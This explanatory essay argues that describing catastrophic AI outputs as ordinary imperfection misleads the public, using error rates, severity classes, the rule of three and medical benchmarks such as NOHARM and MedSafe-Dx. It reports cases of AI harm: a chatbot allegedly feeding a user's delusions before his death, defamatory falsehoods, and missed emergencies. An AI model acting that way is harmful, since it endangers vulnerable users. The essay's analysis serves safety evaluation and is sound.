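# Why describing catastrophic AI outputs as ordinary imperfection misleads safety communication

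## What the framing is and what it would mean for it to mislead

Ordinary-imperfection framing describes a catastrophic AI output in words or numbers that would fit a trivial mistake just as well. A catastrophic output is one that could lead to death, serious injury or other grave and irreversible harm. When such an output becomes public, the company behind the system or a commentator often answers that no model is perfect, that such cases are rare, or that people make mistakes too. These answers are part of safety communication, which is what companies, officials and journalists tell the public about how a product can hurt people. They are usually true, but they may still leave readers with a false picture.

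In March 2026, for example, a Florida father sued Google over the death of his son, Jonathan Gavalas, alleging that the company's chatbot, Gemini, had fed the son's delusions. Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* includes the words "unfortunately AI models are not perfect". The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that this is what you say to someone whose kung pao chicken tastes bad because you gave them the wrong recipe (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old*). Whatever a court decides about the allegations, Google's sentence would fit both the bad recipe and the death, so a reader with no other information could not tell which had happened.

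### Terms

Suppose a restaurant serves 10,000 meals in a month and makes mistakes with 200 of them. In 199 cases, the customer gets the wrong side dish or an overcooked steak. In the other case, a customer who told the waiter about a peanut allergy gets peanuts and ends up in intensive care.

The restaurant's error rate is the share of its outputs that are wrong, with every error counted once whatever its consequences. Here it is 2 percent. Severity is how much harm an error does, or could do if someone acts on it, so the kitchen's mistake would have been just as severe if the customer had spotted the peanuts and pushed the plate away. If the manager sorts the 200 errors into minor, major and catastrophic and reports a count for each, those three categories are severity classes, and the way the errors divide among them is the severity distribution.

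The denominator is the total she divides the number of failures by. If she counts all meals, the catastrophic failure happened once in 10,000. But perhaps only 50 of that month's meals went to people with a serious allergy, the only customers who could have been harmed this way. Those 50 meals are the exposure, the number of situations in which the severe failure could occur, and the failure rate among them is one in 50. Both figures are accurate, and the owner will prefer the first, but an allergic customer needs the second to judge the risk.

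Language models raise the same problem. Wang (2026) points out that a wrong publication date and an invented court ruling each add one to a model's error count. Wang's test, *ERRORQUAKE*, grades the severity of models' factual errors.

### Three forms of the framing

The simplest form of the framing is the appeal to universal imperfection, in which the speaker presents a particular failure as an example of a flaw that all systems share. Google's sentence about Gemini does this. A Google spokesperson did the same in October 2025, after the activist Robby Starbuck sued the company over false statements its AI had made about him. "Hallucinations are a well-known issue for all LLMs", the spokesperson said, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Conservative Activist Sues Google Over AI-Generated Statements* (2025). (LLMs are large language models, and a hallucination is a falsehood that a model presents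 as fact.) The following month Blackburn (2025), a US senator, complained in a letter to Google's chief executive that the company had explained defamatory outputs from another model, Gemma, in much the same way.

The word "hallucination" in these replies covers both a misdated book and a damaging lie about a living person. But Blackburn leaned toward overstatement when she called the episode a "catastrophic failure of oversight", since defamation is at best a borderline case of a catastrophic output. It can permanently ruin a reputation, but it does not usually endanger anyone's life.

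A speaker can also fold a grave failure into an average or a small percentage. Google did this too, without a number, in the first half of its sentence about imperfection, writing that its models "generally perform well" in such conversations. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures how dependably AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, do their work. It deliberately leaves safety out of its overall reliability score, which is an average, because an agent that behaved safely 99 percent of the time and caused catastrophic harm in the other 1 percent would still score well. It also scores how often an agent breaks a rule separately from how much damage results.

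The remaining form compares AI errors with human mistakes. An ethics essay from the Prindle Institute (2026) gives the example of a friend who confidently gives you directions to a new restaurant, then adds that he is only human and nobody is perfect. That caveat would be equally true whether the directions ended one street short or sent you the wrong way up a motorway. According to the National Academies' guidance on risk communication, comparisons can help people grasp magnitudes that would otherwise mean nothing to them. But a comparison alone cannot establish that a risk is acceptable, the guidance adds, because that also depends on things like whether people chose to run the risk and how much they dread the outcome.

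### What "mislead" can mean

These statements can mislead without being false. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), a securities case, the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished pure omissions, where a speaker stays silent, from half-truths, which "state the truth only so far as it goes" and leave out a critical qualification. Mann, in *Justices limit securities liability for omission of material facts*, quotes the opinion's example of a child who eats a whole cake. If he keeps quiet, he has committed a pure omission, but if he tells his parents that he had dessert, he has told them a half-truth. A company that ignores an incident resembles the silent child, while one that answers "not perfect" has made a statement, which could be a half-truth depending on what it leaves out.

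Under European consumer law, whether a practice is misleading depends on its effect on the audience. Article 6 of the EU's 2005 directive on *Unfair Commercial Practices* says a practice can be misleading "even if the information is factually correct", provided that its presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer and lead them to make a purchase or similar decision they would not otherwise have made. Neither the ruling nor the directive is specifically about chatbots, and the replies above did not necessarily break any law. Both are useful here because they place the fault in what a reader comes to believe and do.

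So the charge that ordinary-imperfection framing misleads can mean any of four things, and researchers could test each of them.

1. The reader misjudges how bad the failure is. To find out, give two groups the same incident, one with the "not perfect" sentence and one with the severity class, and ask both how serious it was.
2. The reader misjudges how many people it touches. A small percentage of a very large denominator can be a lot of people, and a percentage of all users says little about the users who were exposed. Here there is a right answer to compare the reader's guess with, if the company has published one.
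3. The reader wrongly assumes that the grave failure shares a cause and a remedy with minor errors, so that general improvement will take care of both. This claim is partly about readers and partly about machines. Wang found that 71 percent of low-severity errors were failures to retrieve a fact correctly, while 39 percent of high-severity errors were fabrications, which suggests different causes. The evidence is modest. Wang is a single independent researcher who tested only open-weight models (models that anyone can download), and the top of the severity scale is reserved for fabrications, so some of the shift is built in.
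4. The reader misjudges what action the failure calls for. Someone who hears that a product is imperfect will probably put up with it and double-check the answers. Someone who hears that it may have contributed to a death might stop a relative from using it, or want an investigation. Companies seldom fill this gap themselves. According to *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of responses to AI harm, the public statements of those responsible "do not often commit to remedy or structural reform".

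A reader can be misled about one of these without being misled about the others. They might know that a man died, and roughly how rare such deaths are, and still believe that the next routine update will fix the problem.

The claim about action has the best-developed test, because medicine has needed one for informed consent. Baruch Fischhoff sets it out in a chapter of *Communicating Risks and Benefits*, a 2011 guide from the US Food and Drug Administration. A message meets his materiality standard if it includes every fact that could change the decisions of a sizeable share of its intended audience. His example is an operation on the carotid artery that lowers the risk of stroke but has risks of its own. Learning of the risk of death should lead an estimated 15 percent of patients to decline the surgery, while learning of the risk of broken teeth should dissuade only 0.01 percent. A surgeon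 who told patients only that "complications occur in a small share of cases" would be accurate about both risks but would not have told them that the surgery could kill them, which is the fact that would change the most decisions.

Communication scholars define framing more broadly. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) describes it as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient, in a way that promotes a certain definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. Entman adds that what a frame omits may matter as much as what it includes. Problem, cause and remedy correspond fairly closely to the claims above. Moral judgement has no counterpart among them, because a researcher can mark a reader's estimate of a number as wrong but cannot mark a verdict on blame in the same way. Entman also warns that the presence of a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences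 anyone's thinking. Close reading of company statements therefore cannot settle whether they mislead, and answering that question requires experiments on readers.

### The widening of "safety"

The word "safety" supplies less of the missing information about severity than it used to. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) argues that the term has undergone concept creep, the psychologist Nick Haslam's name for the gradual stretching of concepts related to harm. Vertical creep extends a concept to milder cases, and horizontal creep extends it to new kinds of case. One of Haslam's examples is bullying, which in the 1970s meant intentional, repeated aggression by a child against a weaker child. It later came to include single and unintentional acts (vertical) and the behaviour of adults at work or online (horizontal).

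Fearnley and Habli's baseline is safety science, the engineering discipline behind the standards for cars and industrial control systems. In that discipline, a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment, and risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Harm to health meant death, injury or severe psychological damage. Fearnley and Habli find that people who write about AI safety have broadened the idea of safety to include systemic injustices, such as biased hiring, and existential risks, meaning human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation. These writers have also included less severe harms, such as anxiety, low mood and compulsive use of social media. Some researchers want safety tests to cover offensive language.

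The same word therefore covers both a rude reply and human extinction. If a company announces that its new model produces a third fewer safety violations, the whole reduction might be in rude replies, while catastrophic outputs are unchanged or more common. Nobody can tell unless the company states which severity class the claim covers. Fearnley and Habli mention a related worry, "safetywashing", in which a developer passes off general capability gains as safety gains.

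They support their case with quotations from policy papers, laws and research articles, but they do not measure how usage changed over the years. Their baseline also comes from a neighbouring field, so some of the creep may only reflect a difference in how AI researchers and engineers use the word. They concede part of this in a footnote. Either way, the word now covers very unequal harms, which is the point that matters here.

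They decline to call the change good or bad, and narrowing the word again would have a drawback. By the family's account, Gavalas turned to Gemini for comfort during a divorce, and the situation escalated. A definition of safety limited to the gravest harm would not have covered those early conversations. Fearnley and Habli also see a benefit in the wider usage, since developers who must argue that a system is acceptably safe now have to specify which harms they mean. Rabanser and colleagues do so in a single line, stating that they use "safety" narrowly, for limits on how severe an agent's operational failures can be.

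### The case for saying that failures are rare

People who defend the "rare" and "not perfect" replies can appeal to the same engineering definition. If risk combines likelihood with severity, then reporting how terrible a failure was without saying how often it happens is a half-truth too. Fearnley and Habli note that eliminating risk altogether is often impossible. A product with enough users will eventually be involved in something terrible. A parent deciding whether to allow a chatbot in the house has good reason to ask whether the danger is one in a thousand or one in a hundred million.

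Alarm can mislead in all the ways described above. Edelson told O'Brien that "AI is sending people on real-world missions which risk mass casualty events". He refers to "people" without saying what share of users he means, and the lawsuit he was describing concerns one man. A reader could easily conclude that such cases are far more common than they are.

Fischhoff's chapter describes a study in which researchers asked first-time mothers what mattered to them in deciding about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, then checked public messages against their answers. Vaccine sceptics addressed the mothers' concerns better than public health officials did. Some mothers worried about adverse reactions, but the officials' messages did not present the officials' view of vaccine safety at all. A sceptic who describes a real adverse reaction without its frequency misleads people, possibly into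 a dangerous choice. Officials who will not discuss the feared harm leave sceptics to explain it. Naming the harm and giving its rate would fix both problems. A company that did this after an AI incident would escape most of the criticism in this report, which concerns statements that give only the reassuring information.

A subtler defence is that readers often already know what the framing leaves out. Most people who came across Google's sentence about Gemini did so in a news story about a death, and three mild words from the company were unlikely to make them think that nothing much had happened. This seems right, and it weakens the claim about severity when a company is replying to a well-publicised event. It weakens the claims about cause and remedy much less, because knowing that someone died doesn't show a reader whether the fix for bad recipes will also prevent the next death. The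 defence doesn't apply to a percentage on a company's website, which readers usually see without any news story.

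## What a single error rate leaves out

A percentage on a company's website shows how often something goes wrong, but describing a risk takes more than that. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) define risk by three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each possible mishap has a scenario, a probability and a consequence, and the risk is the full set of these triplets. For the restaurant, the set would include a spoiled dinner (199 meals in 10,000) and an allergic customer in intensive care (one in 10,000). The 2 percent error rate is the sum of these probabilities, so it doesn't show how serious the consequences are.

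One way to account for consequences is to multiply each scenario's probability by its harm and add up the results, which gives the expected loss. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* describes expected loss as an often-used definition of risk and notes that engineers commonly express the harm in money, so the result is in euros per year.

Kaplan and Garrick thought that defining risk as probability times consequence was misleading, because a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can have the same product. They wrote, "A single number is not a big enough concept". They wanted a curve showing the probability of reaching or exceeding each level of damage. One of their examples plots how often events such as air crashes and dam failures kill at least 10, 100 or 1,000 people. Rabanser and colleagues still use the product in their safety score for AI agents, and even credit it to Kaplan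 and Garrick.

### Two systems that are wrong equally often

Expected loss is still worth computing because it shows differences in harm that an error rate leaves out. Suppose two AI systems each answer a million questions and get 1 percent wrong. All 10,000 of System A's errors are trivial, like a misspelled name. System B makes 9,990 trivial errors and 10 grave ones, like telling someone with heart attack symptoms to sleep it off.

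The table counts a trivial error as one unit of harm. People will disagree about how many units a grave error should count as, so the table shows results for 4, 1,000 and a million. The bottom row shows System B after a hypothetical update that halves its trivial errors and doubles its grave ones.

| System | Trivial errors | Grave errors | Error rate | Expected loss, weight 4 | Expected loss, weight 1,000 | Expected loss, weight 1,000,000 |
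|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 0 | 1% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| B | 9,990 | 10 | 1% | 10,030 | 19,990 | 10,009,990 |
| B, updated | 4,995 | 20 | 0.5% | 5,075 | 24,995 | 20,004,995 |

If a grave error is weighted 1,000 times as heavily as a minor one, System B does twice as much harm as System A. With a weight of a million it does a thousand times as much, and with a weight of 4 it does only 0.3 percent more. Rabanser and colleagues use a scale with that low weight, scoring harm at 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1.0 for high. Their results would still show System B's 10 grave errors, because they apply the scale only to cases where an agent has already broken a rule and also chart violations by severity. An overall average that used the same weights would hide those errors.

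The developer could truthfully announce that the update halves the error rate. But the update removes 4,995 trivial errors and adds 10 grave ones, so it increases the expected loss if one grave error is worse than about 500 trivial ones. Most people would probably say that sending a heart attack patient to bed is worse than misspelling 500 names.

These numbers are invented, but Wang found that real models with nearly equal accuracy can differ substantially in their severity distributions. Reporting severity can also benefit the developer, because an error rate alone doesn't show that a model's failures have become less severe. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method that penalises unsafe outputs in proportion to their severity, and *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that GPT-5's remaining failures were less severe than those of the earlier model o3.

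### Small rates at large scale

If a chatbot fails gravely once in a million messages and handles a billion messages a day, it fails gravely a thousand times a day. The billion is a plausible assumption. ChatGPT had close to a billion weekly users in July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026), and one message a day from each of them would come close to that total.

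Percentages make large differences in reliability hard to see. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares accuracies of 99.9 and 99.999 percent. Both look close to perfect, but over a million queries the first means 1,000 failures and the second means 10.

A failure rate of one in a million fairly describes the risk of a single message, and at that rate the risk is the same whether the chatbot is popular or obscure. But someone who sends 20 messages a day sends 7,300 in a year, and if failures struck at random, that person would have about a 0.7 percent chance, or roughly one in 140, of meeting at least one. A company handling a billion messages a day would have about 365,000 failures a year at the same rate.

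### How much testing would support "less than one in a million"

Any list of scenarios omits the ones nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick therefore add a category called "other", for which the only evidence is that no such scenario has happened yet. A developer whose tests have found no catastrophic outputs is in much the same position, and can use a simple calculation to estimate how strong that evidence is.

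Let p be the true failure rate and n the number of independent tests. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with one, set that probability to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If there were no failures in n tests, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in n.

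In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths from keyhole operations. None of the published series Eypasch examined reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The true rate of such injuries could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

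To support a claimed failure rate of "less than one in a million", a developer needs three million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million. Public safety benchmarks are far smaller. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight of them for the research arm of a security company, and the largest had 2,100 items. The widely used AdvBench has 520 prompts, so a model that passes them all could still fail as often as once in 174. A model with a true failure rate of one in 100,000 would pass all 520 prompts 99.5 percent of the time.

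Kaur does not dismiss benchmarks, though. If a harm occurs in 1 percent of answers, a test of 299 prompts has less than a 5 percent chance of missing it. A small test can therefore show that a failure is uncommon, but not that it is rare enough for a product with a billion messages a day.

The amount of testing needed also increases with the severity of the possible failure. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who starts out undecided between two possible failure rates, one of them half the other. If the higher rate is 1 percent, the regulator needs 915 prompts without a failure before approving the release. If it is one in 10,000, the regulator needs 92,097.

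AI companies can ignore the rule of three, but their critics can just as easily misuse it by treating its upper bound as an estimate. A perfectly safe model would also produce zero failures in 520 tests. Drug-safety guidance applies the rule to side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make them look more common than they are. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper bounds to be conservative may backfire when people rely on them in later decisions. For example, one harm could look worse than another in an expected-loss calculation merely because it had been tested less.

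Three million tests also provide evidence only about the system tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that all the testing for a self-driving car has to use the same version of the software, and that the amount required may be infeasible if the maker updates it often. A chatbot company that handles a billion messages a day would receive three million in under five minutes, but somebody would have to check them for grave failures, and customers would be exposed to those failures.

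### Why correlated failures make it worse

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, but benchmark prompts often are not. Their writers tend to produce many variations on a few templates, and a model that handles one variation will probably handle the next. Kaur corrects for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is how strongly their results correlate. With 25 prompts per family and a modest correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. Three million prompts would then count as only about 880,000 independent ones, and the developer would need about 10 million to make up the difference. The correction is approximate, but correlation within families clearly raises the number of prompts needed.

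Kim and colleagues gave three small language models about 100,000 versions of each of several school maths problems and found that failures clustered strongly. On a problem that asks how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue, about 82 percent of one model's failures came when the blue fraction was 2/7, so a tester who happened not to try 2/7 would have missed most of them.

Software engineers have known for decades that failures can cluster. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review several causes: inputs that trigger a fault can arrive one after another, an initial failure can corrupt the program's internal state, and operating conditions can get steadily harsher. Long chatbot conversations seem similarly vulnerable, since the model's earlier replies become part of the input for its next one. Salako and Zhao also found that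 assuming independence does not always make a reliability claim too optimistic, so correlation is a reason to doubt such a claim but does not automatically refute it.

When failures cluster in certain kinds of conversation, people having those conversations face a much higher failure rate than the overall figure, just as customers with allergies face a higher risk than a restaurant's average diner.

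On the other hand, a tester who knows where failures cluster can look there. Kim and colleagues used early results to identify failure-prone inputs, sampled those more heavily, and reweighted the results to estimate the overall rate. In the best case, this cut the number of runs by a factor of 156. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce a bad output and tracked how the highest of those probabilities grew as they added queries. They then extrapolated that trend to up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested.

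So the three million figure is not fixed. But Kim and colleagues worked with fill-in-the-blank problems that have a known answer, and they left out cases where a model failed too rarely to measure. It is much harder to write a template for every conversation that might end in a death.

### Weights or classes

Severity weights are often arbitrary, which is an obvious objection to using them. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026) proposes a severity-weighted score for software that turns images into text. A language model rates each error from 0 to 4 by how hard it is for a reader to notice and repair, not by how much harm it does. The score treats the levels as equally spaced, so an error at level 4 counts four times as much as one at level 1. In one sample line, six errors in 35 characters give an unweighted rate of 17 percent and a weighted rate of 5 percent. Different spacing would have given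 a different weighted rate.

But a plain error rate also uses weights. It gives every error a weight of 1, so the peanuts count the same as the wrong side dish, and hardly anyone would defend that choice if they had to make it openly. People also don't always need to agree on an exact weight. System B is worse than System A if a grave error has any weight above 1, and to judge the update, people only have to decide whether a grave error is worse than 500 trivial ones.

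A better objection is that a company could choose sensible weights and publish the weighted average. Developers have to make such trade-offs anyway when they decide which faults to fix first, and publishing the weights would at least let outsiders dispute them. Kaplan and Garrick agree that an analyst can reduce a risk curve to one number by assigning a value to each level of damage, but "only at the cost of a great loss of information".

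At a weight of 1,000, System B in the table has an expected loss of 19,990. A system with 19,990 trivial errors and no grave ones would get the same score, so a reader who saw only the score could not tell whether anyone had been put in danger. Manufacturers' risk scores, which multiply several ratings together, have the same problem. If the company publishes a count for each severity class, readers can apply their own weights, which they cannot do with the score alone because the counts can't be recovered from it.

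Reporting errors in separate classes also avoids having to decide how many typing errors equal a death. Kaplan and Garrick allow for this by treating damage as having several dimensions, such as loss of life and loss of property, which an analyst can keep separate. Someone choosing between two products may still need to weigh one class of error against another, but they can choose their own weights.

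Sorting errors into severity classes has drawbacks. People disagree about where the boundaries lie, even in medicine. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians sorted harmful medical advice into five classes, from no harm to death, based on a World Health Organization scheme. When two clinicians disagreed, the study used the more severe label. That is a cautious rule, but a company grading its own failures could choose the less severe label, which would lower its catastrophic count without any change to the product. A class can also hide differences between the errors in it, since an error that kills one person and an error that kills fifty may both count as one catastrophic output.

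The gravest class of errors also usually has the fewest cases, which makes real changes harder to distinguish from chance. System B's grave errors rose from 10 to 20 after the update, but a gap at least that wide would appear about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. The fall in total errors from 10,000 to 5,015 is too large to attribute to chance. A company that wants a statistically solid headline will therefore tend to choose the total, even though the grave errors matter more. Small counts, including zero, need a denominator and a margin of error. If System A made no grave errors in a million tested answers, its true rate could still be three in a million, or 3,000 a day at a billion answers a day.

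## Tests that grade AI errors by severity

A company that wants to publish a count for each severity class first has to grade its model's errors. OpenAI did this in 2025 for a sample of GPT-5's failures at office work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) compared the work of professionals with that of several AI models on tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks took professionals about seven hours each on average. Experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work, and GPT-5 matched or beat the professional about 39 percent of the time.

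GPT-5 lost the other 61 percent of the comparisons, and a loss could reflect anything from thin detail to a dangerous mistake. The researchers therefore asked other experts to sort a subset of the losses into four classes. About 3 percent of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning that the work would be harmful or dangerously wrong if someone used it. About another 26 percent were "bad", meaning unfit for use but not dangerous. In 23 percent, the new grader thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's after all. In the rest, nearly half, GPT-5's work was usable but the professional's was better.

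This breakdown is in an appendix, while the main text discusses how much money the models could save. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that the average cost of a task would fall from $361 to about $306 if an expert tried GPT-5 once, reviewed the result and redid the task if necessary. They acknowledge, also in the appendix, that their estimates leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. If one such mistake in every 1,000 tasks got past the expert's review, an average cost of $55,000 per mistake would cancel the whole saving.

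One commentator multiplied the unrounded share of failures graded catastrophic, 2.7 percent, by the 61.2 percent of tasks that GPT-5 lost, and concluded that the model failed catastrophically on about 1.7 percent of all tasks. He then asked which profession would tolerate an expert who did that. The arithmetic is correct, and a share of tasks is more useful to a customer than a share of failures. But the graders didn't apply the severity scale to the tasks GPT-5 won or to any of the professionals' work, so nobody knows how often the professionals failed catastrophically.

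The class is also very broad. Its examples are insulting a customer, giving the wrong diagnosis, recommending fraud and suggesting actions that will cause physical harm. Insults rarely do grave or irreversible harm, and the 1.7 percent could be mostly insults or mostly wrong diagnoses. The figure also comes from a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times. The exercise is useful mainly because it shows that a developer can grade failures by severity if it chooses to.

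### Errors of omission

Medicine has the most detailed tests of this kind. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) uses 100 real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. It lists 4,249 actions a doctor might take in these cases, such as ordering a particular blood test or starting a particular drug. Three physicians rated how much each action would help or harm the patient. A model reads a case and writes a plan, and a grading program checks the plan against the list.

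One case concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab and wants to continue treatment. In the paper's example of a stronger response, GPT-5.5 cancels the next dose and refers her urgently to an allergist. In the weaker one, Gemini 2.5 Pro goes ahead with the next infusion, at a slower rate and with other drugs to reduce the reaction.

A plan can fail by recommending something harmful (an error of commission) or by leaving out something the patient needs (an error of omission). In the first version of the study, from December 2025, 31 models made between 11.8 and 40.1 severe errors per 100 cases. Because one plan can contain several severe errors, the share of cases with at least one was lower, at 22.2 percent for the worst model. The trade site PPC Land applied that figure to "the most sophisticated" models available, qualified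 only by "up to", so a reader could easily have mistaken the worst result for a typical one.

A July 2026 revision adds newer models and ten variations of each case, for a total of 1,100 tasks. The share of cases with a potentially severe error now ranges from 2.9 percent for the best model to 24.6 percent for the worst. But Wu and colleagues report correlations of 0.5 to 0.85 between versions of the same case, so by the design-effect formula the 1,100 tasks are equivalent to only about 115 to 185 independent ones. The study's margins of error account for this correlation.

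More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions. An error rate that counts only false statements can miss these, since a plan can be accurate in every sentence and still fail to send someone for an urgent scan. The finding also suggests that a cautious model isn't necessarily safe. As a control, Wu and colleagues scored a plan that offered only reassurance in every case, with no tests or treatment. It contained no harmful recommendations but did worse than every model, with a potentially severe error in 37 percent of cases. In the first version of the study, safety was highest among models with moderate restraint, and GPT-5's safety score rose when the researchers prompted it to be less restrained.

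The control also changes how to read the number needed to harm, a statistic used in the first version. Wu and colleagues calculate it by dividing 1 by the share of cases with at least one severe error, which would give about 34 for the best model in the July results and about 4 for the worst. Doctors normally use the term to compare two groups. If 3 percent of patients on a drug have a stroke, against 2 percent on a placebo, the drug adds one percentage point of risk and its number needed to harm is 100. Wu and colleagues don't subtract a baseline rate, so a doctor who knew only the usual meaning might conclude that for every four patients, the worst model endangers one who would otherwise have been fine. But even that model reduced the share of cases with potentially severe harm, from 37 percent when nothing was done to 24.6 percent.

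A doctor's advice is a more realistic alternative to an AI's. In the first version, ten internists worked through 30 of the cases without AI tools, and some models produced safer plans than the internists did. The 2026 versions replaced this small comparison with a randomised study of 101 physicians. Each physician wrote plans for two cases with ordinary reference works, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved their scores, but the best models alone did considerably better. Many physicians left out good advice that GPT-5.4 had just given them. On average, physicians sent it only 1.8 messages per case.

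The scoring may have favoured the models somewhat. The list of possible actions began as suggestions from eight language models, so a sensible step that only a human would think of might earn no credit. A doctor may also not write down advice she would give the patient in person, which the grading program would count as an omission. Physicians did make a larger share of their errors in counselling, and a smaller share in diagnosis, than the models did.

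### Similar error rates, different severity

If the most accurate models also made the fewest grave errors, a plain error rate would be a decent guide to severity, and there would be little need to report severity separately. Wang used ERRORQUAKE to test how closely severity follows accuracy. It put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight models and rated the severity of each answer from 0 (correct) to 4, in half-point steps. Other language models did most of the rating, and each answer went to two of them, drawn from a pool that excluded the model being tested.

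On a subset of about 4,000 questions, Qwen3-Next-80B was wrong 59 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 61 percent. But Llama made 9,750 errors rated 3 or higher for severity per million questions, three times Qwen's 3,252. Wang found 58 pairs of models with similar error rates but a statistically significant difference in how often they made errors this severe.

Wang's headline example is much weaker. It relies on a slope that describes how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises, a method borrowed from earthquake research. A shallow slope is supposed to mean that a model's rare errors are catastrophic. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B were both wrong on 58.6 percent of questions, and DeepSeek's slope was far shallower, so it should have been more dangerous. Yet in the appendix, they have almost identical rates of errors rated 3 or higher (4,261 and 4,260 per million, or 17 errors each),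 and DeepSeek made fewer errors rated 2.5 or higher than Ministral did.

This is probably because the software chose a different starting point for each model. In the full results, it fitted DeepSeek's slope to all errors from 0.5 upwards and Ministral's only to those from 2.5 upwards, so the two slopes cover different ranges. The starting point also affects Wang's finding that larger models have shallower slopes. When Wang fitted every model from 1.5 upwards, the correlation between slope and size changed from −0.56 to +0.84. Counting the errors in each severity class avoids this problem because it doesn't require fitting a curve.

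Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026) publishes such counts for 20 models, including some of the strongest of autumn 2026. Each model reads a general practitioner's notes on a synthetic patient and decides whether to flag a dangerous condition. A model loses seven points for missing a serious case and one point for escalating a harmless one. The first two columns of figures below are Cortico's results. The other two show what each model's error rate would be for two different mixes of patients if every mistake counted equally.

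| Model | Serious cases missed | Harmless cases escalated | Error rate if half the patients are seriously ill | Error rate if one in 20 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% | 15% | 26% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.0% | 29.2% | 16% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0% | 16.9% | 16% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.4% | 6.9% | 28% | 9% |

When half the patients are seriously ill, GPT-6.1 Sol and the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 have the same error rate, although Haiku misses more than seven times as many serious cases. If only one patient in 20 is seriously ill, which is closer to an ordinary doctor's surgery, the ranking reverses. Llama 3.1 8B then has the lowest error rate of all 20 models, even though it misses half the serious cases, because it rarely raises false alarms. A program that sent every patient home would have an even lower error rate of 5 percent.

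A weighted score can also mislead readers about how often a model misses emergencies. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5 out of 100, and GPT-5.2, an older model that Cortico included to measure progress, scored 60.9. Yet GPT-5.2 missed 2.0 percent of serious cases, almost the same share as Opus. Opus scored higher because it raised fewer false alarms and named the right danger more often.

General benchmark scores are not a reliable substitute for these measurements either, at least among the best models. In one of the 2026 versions of NOHARM, scores on other benchmarks typically explained about 53 percent of the variation in severe error rates across all models, but only 9 percent among the better half. Part of that drop is expected, since any correlation weakens among models that are already similar. Still, a buyer choosing between two leading models would learn very little about their severe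 errors from general test scores.

Averages can also hide how badly a model fails when it does fail. *Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, 2026) asked four models to explain expressions in Saudi dialect, such as a compliment that literally means "may God whiten your face". It deducted points for misleading additions, so an answer could score below zero. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 had similar averages, 52.6 and 50.7 percent, but GPT-5.6's worst answer scored −44.8 percent and Gemini's only −6.2 percent. These are single answers on a 31-question test, and the stakes of misreading an idiom are low.

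### Predicting grave errors from minor ones

Grave errors are rare and take a lot of testing to find, so it would help developers to be able to estimate how often they occur from minor errors. Seismologists similarly use frequent small earthquakes to estimate how often large ones occur. Wang tried this with AI models by fitting each model's slope to its errors on easy questions, then predicting how many errors rated 3 or higher it would make on hard ones.

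The attempt mostly failed, missing both criteria Wang had set in advance. The predictions were supposed to rank the models with a correlation of at least 0.75, but the correlation was 0.44. At least 65 percent of the predictions were supposed to fall within a factor of 1.5 of the true count, but only four of the 21 did, and the other 17 were all too low. Wang reports these and other failures openly.

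Hard questions seem to have made errors of every severity more common, and results on the easy questions did not show by how much. A company that relies on a model's good record on routine requests may therefore underestimate how often it fails gravely on difficult ones. The evidence comes from trivia, so the size of the effect could be quite different for a medical or emotional crisis. But an underestimate is worrying because it makes a product look safer than it is.

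### How far graders agree

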